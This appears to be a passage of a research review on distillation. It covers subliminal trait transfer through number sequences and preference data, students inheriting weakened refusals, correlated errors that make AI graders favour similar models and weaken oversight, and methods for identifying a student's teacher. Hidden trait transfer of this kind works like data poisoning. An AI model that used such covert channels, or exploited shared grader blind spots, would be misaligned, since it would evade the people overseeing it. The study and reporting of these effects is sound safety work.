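Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared the explanations on the same Qwen students. For every pair of traits in a group of 30, they measured how much a teacher with one trait raised the student's probability of naming the other. They then tested how well different measures predicted this transfer in 12 settings. The effect of adding the teacher's vector to the original model correlated with the transfer at 0.35 to 0.81. The correlations for two measures based on entangled tokens ranged from −0.13 to 0.44 and were often close to zero.

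*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) challenges the steering account as well. It reports that students imitated a steering vector when their teacher had one, but not when the teacher's trait came from a prompt. Blank and colleagues' result is stronger evidence about cause, because they removed the vector and observed what happened to transfer. But undoing the student's vector did not remove the whole trait, so something else may also contribute.

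The tokens a teacher writes are only loosely tied to the vector inside the model. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, showed this by banning the characters that a teacher overused. In 102 of 192 combinations of trait and text format, the teacher began to overuse a new character. A snail-loving teacher that could no longer write digits wrote "Snail" instead. When that word was banned, it wrote "snai", and when "sna" was banned, it wrote "snill" and "snoo". The teacher's internal vector kept nearly the same direction as its text changed. The widest ban left the character frequencies of a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher 81% as different as before but cut transfer to a quarter, so not every remaining difference helped a student pick up the trait.

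### A topic more than an opinion

The student may not acquire exactly its teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong found that a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of their 900 cases, another trait gained more than the teacher's own.

Amjith and colleagues at MIT tested whether a student model picks up its teacher's attitude toward a subject or only a focus on that subject. They used Qwen3-VL, which processes both text and images, and collected 100,000 number sequences from each teacher. Some teachers had a positive attitude toward the subject, some had a negative one, and others focused on it heavily without either attitude.

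They first looked for a change in how the students represented images. They calculated the direction in the model's internal activity that separates, for example, photos of cats from photos of other animals, then showed each student unrelated pictures such as clouds. In 53 of the 56 students, training on numbers had shifted the representations of these pictures towards the teacher's subject. The shift was small for animals and colours, averaging 5.4% of the distance between the two groups of photos, and only 0.8% with 10,000 sequences. In the owl and crimson tests, it was about as large when the teacher hated the subject as when it loved it.

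These 53 students had not necessarily acquired a preference that they would state. The researchers tested for that with separate questions, such as "What animal do you love?"

| Answers that name the subject as loved or favourite | Student of a teacher that loves it | Student of a teacher that hates it |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 42% | 39% |
| Owl | 9% | 0% |
| Crimson | 65% | 3% |

The original model named cats in 8% of its answers, so training on data from teachers told to hate cats had made students much more likely to say they loved them. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students of these teachers almost never said cats, while the third did so 60% of the time. But for owls and crimson, the teacher's attitude clearly affected the answers. Students reliably learn the subject of their teacher's instructions, and sometimes also the teacher's attitude toward it.

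Inherited preferences can also affect generated images. The image generator Qwen-Image uses the same Qwen model to process its prompts. When that model was replaced with a student of a teacher that prefers cats, the share of cats among the generator's pictures for "My favorite cute creature" rose by 8.9 percentage points. Students of teachers that prefer particular colours or art styles had almost no such effect.

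### How much of the teacher's change reaches the student

König and colleagues weakened their teacher models' refusals by varying amounts, and students trained on the teachers' harmless answers inherited the weakness. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with, and the share of the teacher's change that the student inherited.

| Strength of the alteration | Qwen 2.5: teacher, student | Share transferred | Llama 2: teacher, student | Share transferred |
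|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 6 | – | 1, 2 | – |
| 0.10 | 23, 12 | 0.32 | 14, 1 | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59, 25 | 0.35 | 45, 5 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83, 41 | 0.44 | 94, 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92, 60 | 0.61 | 97, 33 | 0.32 |

The share rose steadily in Qwen but not in Llama. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's original safety training may have resisted small changes. With only 100 requests per model, the smaller shares are very uncertain, and the negative one is probably noise. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's answers to the test requests were also garbled, so 0.25 is a more reliable estimate for that model than 0.32.

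### A fragile effect

Small changes to the data or the training can stop the transfer. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal, and so does paraphrasing, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. Blank and colleagues found that training with Adam, a common method that scales each parameter's updates separately, passed the trait on. Plain gradient descent did not, because a few parameters with very large gradients overwhelmed the weak signal.

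Nief and colleagues found that the student's system prompt could switch the trait on and off. They trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default prompt, which names the model and its maker. When they tested the student with the same prompt, up to 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves. With no system prompt, 12.9% did, not far above the original rate of 8.9%. The effect depended largely on the word "Qwen" in the prompt and on the early layers of the network.

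They also found that transfer was strongest with a moderate number of added LoRA parameters and vanished when they trained the whole model. They concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA. But in later experiments that tuned the learning rate for each setup and used up to a million examples, the trait transferred at every LoRA size and with full training. Large-scale training is therefore not automatically safe, although it seems to need much more data to transfer the same trait.

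Results also vary between models and traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues found strong transfer in Qwen, less in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. In Qwen, the share of answers naming Donald Trump as a favourite politician rose from about 0.06% to 78%, but training on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made students less likely to name those animals. Traits also transferred through chess moves, though usually less well. The researchers expected single-digit numbers to transfer less of the trait than three-digit ones, but they transferred more.

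### When related effects cross model families

The number experiments fail between different base models because a trait's vector affects random-looking numbers differently in each model. Blank and colleagues tested this by adding a trait's vector to one model and measuring whether that model got better at predicting another model's text. Adding OLMo's own trait vectors made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

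Hidden effects can cross families when the teacher selects text instead of writing it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with ordinary preference data, in which each prompt $x$ has a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. They gave a teacher a system prompt $s$, such as an instruction to reply in Spanish, and scored each pair by

$$w=\log\frac{P(y^+\mid x,s)}{P(y^-\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{P(y^+\mid x)}{P(y^-\mid x)} .$$

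A high score means the instruction made the teacher favour the preferred answer more strongly. If the preferred answer went from 3 times as likely as the other answer to 3.3 times, the score would be 0.095. The researchers kept only the highest-scoring pairs. None of these contained Spanish, but a student trained on them replied in Spanish, even if it belonged to a different model family.

They explain this by treating each example and each instruction as a vector. Most examples point very slightly towards or away from "reply in Spanish", and thousands pointing towards it add up to a strong push. For this to work across model families, the teacher and student must associate the same examples with the same behaviour. That is plausible for ordinary text, which different models learned to interpret from similar sources, but much less so for random numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects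 Using Text Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes this method from classic subliminal learning by its transfer between different models.

Models that judge a student's outputs can also pass on hidden traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student picked up a judge model's trait through the scores it gave, and removing the difference in scores between judges stopped the transfer. The effect was unreliable, and a trait that passed to one student could fail to pass to another.

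Even the original kind of transfer may not strictly require a shared model family. Velmurugan cites work by Brockers and colleagues in which transfer still occurred after changes to a network's architecture, as long as the output layers stayed aligned. Models share more through ordinary prose than through numbers, which may be why a cautious attitude passed between unrelated models through answers to science questions, and why student models can pick up a teacher's name from its writing.

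<!-- Note to the editor: this section leaves out two details from the brief, the "5 to 18% of tokens" figure and the finding that training one early layer suffices. Both appear only in S15 and S16, which are copies of the Schrodi et al. paper. The researcher's note says the tool refused that paper as "not to be used" and said not to seek it elsewhere. I therefore used neither page and described the work only as other papers report it. If you clear the pages, both details belong in the paragraph on divergence tokens. -->

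## Why models from different companies write and err alike

Language models from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended questions and make the same mistakes on questions with one right answer. They may have been trained on outputs from the same models, but they also learned from much of the same human text and went through similar training. Their resemblance is therefore weak evidence of which models were trained on which others' outputs.

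### The same answer where many would do

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for slogans and ideas. They gave 100 of these to 25 models, and each model answered each request 50 times. They measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. A score of 1 is a perfect match. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe some phone cases.

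These scores are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study by Jiang and colleagues passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared request explains only part of the similarity. But the original study had no human answers to the same requests, so it can't show how similar people's answers would have been.

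In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for one-word answers. Each model received 96 different requests, such as "Name a tree", and answered each one eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers, and in 28 categories one answer made up at least 80%. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

Parikh also compared the models with people in 20 categories, using existing records of the first example each person gave. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Only 31% of people said "oak". The comparison is rough, since the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who had listed as many examples as they could. But the gap is large, and it remained when each model counted only once.

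Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the task and the company. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, comparing only models from different companies. On a task asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. In Parikh's test, newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more of the common answers, while several of the latest Claude models gave fewer. Models of the same tier showed no clear overall trend.

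### The same wrong answer

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4% of the questions and will choose the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time:

$$0.2\times0.2\times\tfrac13\approx1.3\%.$$

If the two models give the same wrong answer on 8% of the questions, they must tend to fail on the same questions. If their failures were independent, they would give the same wrong answer on at most 4% of the questions, even if they always chose the same wrong option when both failed.

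The cause could still lie in the questions. Suppose 30% of them are hard, each model misses two-thirds of the hard ones and no others, and three-quarters of the wrong answers to each hard question are the same tempting option. Two models with no influence on each other would then both be wrong on 13.3% of all questions and give the same wrong answer on 7.9%.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

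| Collection | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. In one extreme case from Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Tempting wrong answers could hardly produce such a close match. One model may derive from the other, or both from a third, but the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

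Random choice is also an imperfect baseline. If both models tend to pick option C when unsure, they will agree more than a third of the time even if they share no false beliefs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude models still seemed to share some confident errors, but the test had only 46 questions.

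Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. The measure is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. In the example with hard questions, the models agree on 81.3% of questions (both are right on 73.3% and give the same wrong answer on 7.9%), compared with 65.3% expected by chance, so $\kappa$ is about 0.46. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its final choice.

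Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. As the example shows, a high $\kappa$ can come from the questions alone. But similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

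Newer models also tend to fail on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on a mixture of benchmarks and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In a larger test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems.

### Weighing the causes

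Several causes could produce the same resemblance. The table lists the comparison that would best isolate each one, and the closest evidence available.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A common teacher | Train copies of one base model on different teachers' answers, and different base models on one teacher's | Direct experiments on style, but few on errors |
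| Web contamination | Pretrain matching models with and without machine-written pages | Tests of base models that may have seen such pages |
| The same human text | Test base models trained only on text from before chatbots | Comparisons with people's answers |
| Similar preference training | Test a model before and after each stage of training | Direct tests of a few open models |
| The same models as graders | Train copies of one model with different graders | Studies of graders' preferences |
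| Greater accuracy | Compare equally accurate models trained on different data | Statistical adjustments |

Preference training does not seem to be the main cause of this similarity in the open models that researchers have tested stage by stage. Parikh found that OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer among the 105 models 23% of the time as a base model, 54% after supervised fine-tuning and 57% after all later training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) also found that answers to open-ended requests were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training could still contribute indirectly, if the teacher model that wrote the fine-tuning answers had itself been preference-trained.

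Supervised fine-tuning could have taught OLMo these answers or brought out ones it already favoured. Parikh's results mostly support the second explanation. Out of about six common answers, base models gave the most common one the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

Fortier and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on other topics. The model then clearly preferred certain metaphors, such as comparing time to a river. Adding a single example of the preferred metaphor for each topic raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model needed five to seven copies to learn that comparison. A teacher's outputs can therefore easily strengthen a preference the student already has, and can also introduce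 a new one through repetition.

OLMo may have acquired its preference for the word "serendipity" this way. The 32-billion-parameter base model never chose it in 199 attempts to pick a word, but after supervised fine-tuning the model chose it 14% of the time. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In the tool-use examples, an artificial random-word tool returns it more often than any other word. Parikh did not retrain the model without these examples, so the link remains a correlation.

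It is harder to tell whether base models learned their favourite metaphors from people or from other models. When Fortier and colleagues began a prompt with "Sure! Happy to help", the base version of Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% of answers, and Qwen3 did so in 76%. All three models are recent enough that their pretraining data could include chatbots' writing. Repeating the test on a model such as Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT, would help distinguish the two explanations.

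Word frequency in human text explains little of the models' preference for their top answers. Of all the answers the models gave in a category, their top answer was also the most common word in human text in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories. A program that chose among those answers in proportion to their frequency would have given the top answer 12% of the time on average, while the models gave it 63% of the time. But models could also learn from human text that an oak is a typical tree, regardless of how often the word appears. When each model had one vote, 92% of the votes went to answers that at least one person had given. People and models may also be drawn to some of the same wrong answers. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared the choices of people and models on 502 reading questions and found that the models' answers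 gave some indication of which wrong options attracted people.

Graders could make models more alike by rewarding the same answers. Jiang and colleagues found that models used as graders matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. Training with such a grader could push a model towards one of several good answers, though the finding doesn't show how large this effect is. Models trained with different graders might also become more alike, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that graders from different vendors made errors in the same places. The study could not separate shared training from other causes of these errors, such as reading instructions too literally.

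Greater accuracy could make errors more alike because better models make fewer careless mistakes of their own, so the questions they still miss are mostly ones that are hard for every model. Some of these are impossible to answer, and models can all fail them even if none was trained on another's outputs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that its hardest questions included one that depended on a document missing from the prompt, one about a ruling too recent for the models' training data, and one with a contradictory answer option.

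The statistical evidence that accuracy makes models err alike is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of Helm, a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy went with 5.5 percentage points more agreement on errors, compared with 2.2 points for belonging to the same company. In the Hugging Face data, the same rise in accuracy went with only 1.4 points more agreement, compared with 6.6 for the same company and 7.6 for the same architecture. More accurate models also tend to be newer, so they are more likely to have trained on other models' text. Accuracy also cannot explain why models output "oak" when any tree would be a correct answer.

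Among the possible causes of similar style, a shared teacher has the strongest experimental support. Sun and colleagues made two companies' models write alike by training them on the same ChatGPT conversations. The questions themselves probably explain part of the agreement in errors, but the available studies do not show how much of the rest comes from teachers.

### Family trees built from vocabulary

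Some researchers try to trace these influences by arranging models in a family tree. *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (dbreunig, 2025) describes a tool by Sam Paech, who maintains the benchmark EQ-Bench. The tool collects creative writing from each model and profiles the words and phrases that model uses unusually often. Software designed for biology then places models with similar profiles on nearby branches.

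Such a tree can reveal an unexpected resemblance worth investigating, but it doesn't show how the resemblance arose. If models B and C share many of their favourite phrases, C may have been trained on B's outputs, B on C's, or both on outputs from model A or web pages that A wrote. In a biological tree, each branch also usually splits from one parent, whereas a student model can have several teachers. If half its data came from Claude and half from GPT, any single position on the tree would be misleading. Fine-tuning can also change a model's style so much that two models with the same base end up far apart. The same problems affect scores that treat the similarity of two models' answers as a "distillation degree".

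Parikh's one-word answers show how uncertain individual branches can be. Of the 93 models with relatives in the survey, 56 were closest to a member of their own family, compared with about 43 expected by chance, given how often each model gave uncommon answers. Families as a whole therefore had distinctive habits. But when Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models separately, no pair shared significantly more rare answers than expected. A vocabulary tree may do better because longer writing contains more clues than 96 single words, but it needs a similar check against chance.

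### Less varied writing and lenient graders

People who use these models for ideas can end up writing more alike. Patel and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some writers had access to AI-generated ideas. Readers judged these writers' stories better and more creative than those of writers working alone, but the stories written with AI ideas also resembled one another more.

Asking a second model may not add much variety if it has the same favourites, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that using different prompts reliably made answers more varied. Models may still settle on a new favourite. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different ones, compared with four for an ordinary request, but 44% of the answers were "durian".

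Shared errors also make models unreliable graders of one another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and scored other models against them. This method marks a wrong answer correct whenever both models make the same mistake. In the earlier example with hard questions, a model that is 80% accurate would score 81.3% against the other model's answers. It would lose credit for some correct answers but gain almost 8 points from shared mistakes. If the two models' errors were unrelated, it would score 65.3%. In the real data, graders overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

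Goel and colleagues found that graders favored models similar to themselves even when judging written answers. They had nine models grade 39 others' answers to 8,707 questions, without giving the graders an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all nine graders, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the grader was 0.84. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good grader, but the correlation remained significant for every grader after adjusting for accuracy, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65.

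Choosing a grader from another company only partly solves the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two graders accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

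If two graders each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of those claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%, while halving each grader's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading their verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

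Adding more graders also has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two. In Chen's mathematics test, all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of the problems, so no method that chooses one of their answers, including a majority vote, could have scored above 94.8%.

Similar errors also reduce what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models improved most on tasks where their original mistakes differed from the smaller models' mistakes (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). Differences in accuracy explained part of this correlation, and adjusting for them weakened it to −0.35.

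## Identifying the teacher from text alone

Teacher attribution is the task of identifying which model taught a student model, using only the student's answers. It is usually harder than identifying which model wrote an unlabelled dataset, because the dataset contains the teacher's own words, while a student's answers also reflect its base model and any training that came after distillation.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how far students' writing departs from their teachers' by training a classifier to tell their answers apart. The classifier was right 74.6% of the time for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. If the students had copied their teachers perfectly, it could have done no better than 50%.

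### Which model wrote a dataset

Sun and colleagues showed with their classifier that unedited text is easy to attribute. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested how well attribution works after rewriting. Seven models wrote about companies' financial risks, and a classifier learned to tell them apart by their words and word pairs. Another model then rewrote the test passages.

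| Version of the passage | Attributed to the right model |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% |
| Rewritten to make its source harder to detect | 46.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of human company filings | 29.0% |

Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. Even after the passages were rewritten, a separate classifier could distinguish them from human writing almost perfectly. That test was easier than most, because the human texts were extracts from filings while the models had written summaries. Still, an investigator could be confident that a model wrote a dataset but have little idea which one.

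Accuracy rose above 99% when Armstrong trained a classifier on the same kinds of rewriting it was tested on. When one kind was missing from training, accuracy on that kind averaged 95.7%, with a low of 83.4% for the company style. An investigator therefore benefits from knowing roughly how someone edited the text. Allowing the classifier to give no answer helped only with some kinds of rewriting. With that option, it named a single wrong model for 0.3% of paraphrased passages, but for 40.8% of passages rewritten in the company style.

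Lighter editing reduces attribution accuracy less. Modarres and colleagues correctly attributed 81.4% of answers from eight models, and 77.9% after another model had paraphrased about a third of the sentences. Paraphrasing every sentence lowered accuracy to 71.9%, and it fell to 55.9% when they also removed formatting, punctuation and the words at the beginning and end.

New model versions also make identification harder. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, a tool that adapts a separate language model to each family's writing and checks which adapted model best predicts a text. It needs no access to the model that wrote the text. Trained on one old version from each of five families, ATLAS was right 99.7% of the time on similar text, 84.3% on newer versions and 74.3% when the kind of writing changed as well.

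These studies attribute one passage at a time, but a dataset may come from several models. Suppose model A wrote 30% of it and model B the rest, and a classifier is right 97% of the time on each. It will attribute 31.2% of the passages to A. An investigator who knows the error rate can correct this:

$$\frac{0.312-0.03}{0.97-0.03}=0.30.$$

If editing has lowered the accuracy to 60% without the investigator's knowledge, the classifier will attribute 46% of the text to A, and the same correction will give 45.7% instead of the true 30%. Text that people and models wrote together is even harder to attribute, and Ko and colleagues leave it to future work.

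### Part-of-speech templates

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) introduced teacher attribution as a research problem in *Who Taught You That?*. The student models were copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The five candidate teachers were Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Llama 3. Each teacher produced training data for seven tasks: three kinds of summary, three sets of multiple-choice questions and the Alpaca instructions. For the multiple-choice questions, the teachers wrote reasoning that led to the correct answer.

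The researchers first compared the students' texts with those of each candidate teacher. This worked poorly because texts about the same subject share many words whoever wrote them. On one set of science questions, a student of the smaller Llama had a word-overlap score of 0.54 with its teacher and 0.56 with the larger Llama and with Mixtral. Across the experiments, the similarity scores' average AUC, the chance that a true match scores higher than a false one, was about 0.52, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

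Another test was whether teachers found their own students' text the most predictable. This test requires the teachers' probabilities, and it was also unreliable. Gemma, for example, gave a high perplexity to film-review summaries by its own student, meaning it found them hard to predict.

What worked better was to ignore the words and look at sentence structure. A part-of-speech template is a recurring sequence of word classes. Take the sentence "Let me check the total." A program labels its six tokens verb, pronoun, verb, determiner, noun and full stop. Sliding a window of four along the sentence gives three templates:

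- verb, pronoun, verb, determiner ("Let me check the")
- pronoun, verb, determiner, noun ("me check the total")
- verb, determiner, noun, full stop ("check the total.")

"Help us find a route" gives the same three templates without sharing any words. Some models use certain templates much more than others. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the ten most characteristic templates of one Qwen model all occurred in variants of "let me".

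Wadhwa and colleagues collected the 50 most common four-part templates in the teachers' texts. Each template became a feature $x_j$, equal to 1 if a text contained it and 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression on the teachers' texts, which gives teacher $k$ the probability

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{b_k+\sum_j w_{kj}x_j}}{\sum_m e^{b_m+\sum_j w_{mj}x_j}}.$$

The weight $w_{kj}$ measures how strongly template $j$ indicates teacher $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant for each teacher. If a template's weight is 1.2 higher for Mistral than for Gemma, finding it in a text multiplies the odds of Mistral relative to Gemma by $e^{1.2}\approx3.3$. Finally, they applied the classifier to the students' texts. The table compares it with two classifiers that used the words themselves. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

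| Task | BERT, a small language model | Sequences of one to four words | Part-of-speech templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 46% | 58% | 60% |
| Medical summaries | 55% | 68% | 71% |
| Film-review summaries | 40% | 44% | 54% |
| Common-sense questions | 44% | 56% | 69% |
| Science questions | 38% | 48% | 51% |
| Questions on physical relationships | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| Alpaca instructions | 51% | 56% | 55% |

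Templates did best on six of the seven tasks, but their average lead over word sequences was only about 6 points. Words therefore carry information about the teacher, but a classifier has to learn which ones matter. Raw similarity fails because it gives weight to every word, including those that reflect the topic.

An overall accuracy of 60% is not enough to tell whether combining many answers from one student would identify its teacher. The classifier might recognise each of the five teachers' students 60% of the time, in which case combining answers would usually work. Or it might always recognise the students of three teachers and never those of the other two, in which case more answers would not help with those two.

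### The "distillation degree"

Similarity also played a large part in a widely noticed ranking from early 2025. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how heavily well-known models had been distilled. In the first of two tests, they used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training, to make models contradict the facts about their identity. In the second, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content.

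Llama 3.1 70B was the least similar to GPT-4o (3.63), followed by ByteDance's Doubao Pro (3.72), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.74), Gemini 2.0 Flash (3.88) and Mistral Large 2 (3.90). GLM-4 Plus and Microsoft's Phi-4 both scored about 4.05, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Qwen 2.5 72B 4.14 and Qwen-Max 4.17. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24. On the identity test, GLM-4 Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers most often, while Claude and Doubao gave almost none. Lee and colleagues concluded that most well-known models were highly distilled, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions.

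Other results in the paper undermine this conclusion. On mathematics problems, six models that DeepSeek had openly distilled from R1 scored only 3.24 to 3.78 for similarity to R1. Claude scored 4.11 against GPT-4o on the same problems, so by this measure a supposedly independent model was closer to GPT-4o than R1's students were to R1. Gemini's reasoning model scored 4.43 against OpenAI's o1-preview. Reasoning models and ordinary assistants write differently, so their scores may not be comparable, but in that case a single scale cannot measure distillation in both.

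The identity test has similar problems. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on a lot of GPT-written data, yet the model mostly named Microsoft, alone or with OpenAI, as its developer. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B claimed a link to OpenAI or Anthropic in 20.8% of tests, and the post-trained version in 0.1%. Lee and colleagues interpret this as base models being more distilled. But the post-trained model was made from the base model, so it had seen all the same text and more, and post-training had probably taught it its own name.

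Lee and colleagues showed that training can raise the similarity score. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on reference answers to the test questions, and its score on one set rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. But they acknowledge that models probably see other models' outputs in public web data, so a high score could come from web contamination instead of deliberate distillation.

### Students that have trained further

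Wadhwa and colleagues tested students straight after distillation, but companies often train a model further before releasing it. Jang and colleagues developed SCOUT, a method that needs only text, and tested 12 public models that various groups had made by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 students. SCOUT builds a profile of each candidate by averaging its use of templates over many prompts, and drops the templates that all the candidates use about equally.

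SCOUT also corrects for the fact that some candidates write in such an ordinary way that every model resembles them. Let $\delta_i(S,T)$ be the distance between student $S$'s answer to prompt $i$ and candidate $T$'s profile. For $N$ prompts, the score is

$$Z(S,T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)}{\sigma(T)},$$

where $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance of the other candidates' answers from $T$'s profile, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances. The lowest score wins. Suppose a student's distance is 0.40 from candidate A and 0.45 from candidate B. If the other candidates average 0.42 from A and 0.60 from B, and the spread is 0.05 for both, the scores are −0.4 and −3. B is the better match even though A is closer.

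Given ten candidate teachers, SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 models, on both mathematics and conversation prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues' method identified R1 for nine models on mathematics prompts and one on conversation prompts. SCOUT also correctly found that the two original Qwen models were not students of R1. The 12 models descend from the same two students and have the same teacher, so they are not 12 independent tests. But further training, mostly reinforcement learning, had not erased R1's sentence patterns.

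Training on a second teacher's answers can erase traces of the first. Jang and colleagues trained each of 18 students further on 800 answers from a different teacher, with a separate run for each of the two alternatives. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 29 of 36 cases after only 80 answers, and in all 36 after 200. In another experiment, with 1,000 new answers, they removed the new teacher from the list of candidates to test whether SCOUT could still identify the old one. It did so in 6 of 18 cases, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

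This problem limits every text-only method. Let $d$ be the largest difference in probability that two training histories give to any set of possible answers. Jang and colleagues show that a method choosing between two equally likely histories can be right at most $(1+d)/2$ of the time. If $d$ is 0.2, the limit is 60%. A failure to find a teacher is therefore not evidence that its outputs were never used.

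### Missing, related and multiple teachers

Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier always picks a teacher from its list of candidates, even if the real teacher isn't on it. SCOUT can give no answer when no candidate stands out. Jang and colleagues tested it with four candidates on two groups of 19 students each, one trained on mathematics and the other on conversation. It identified the teacher of 18 students in the mathematics group and 15 in the conversation group. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT never picked a wrong one.

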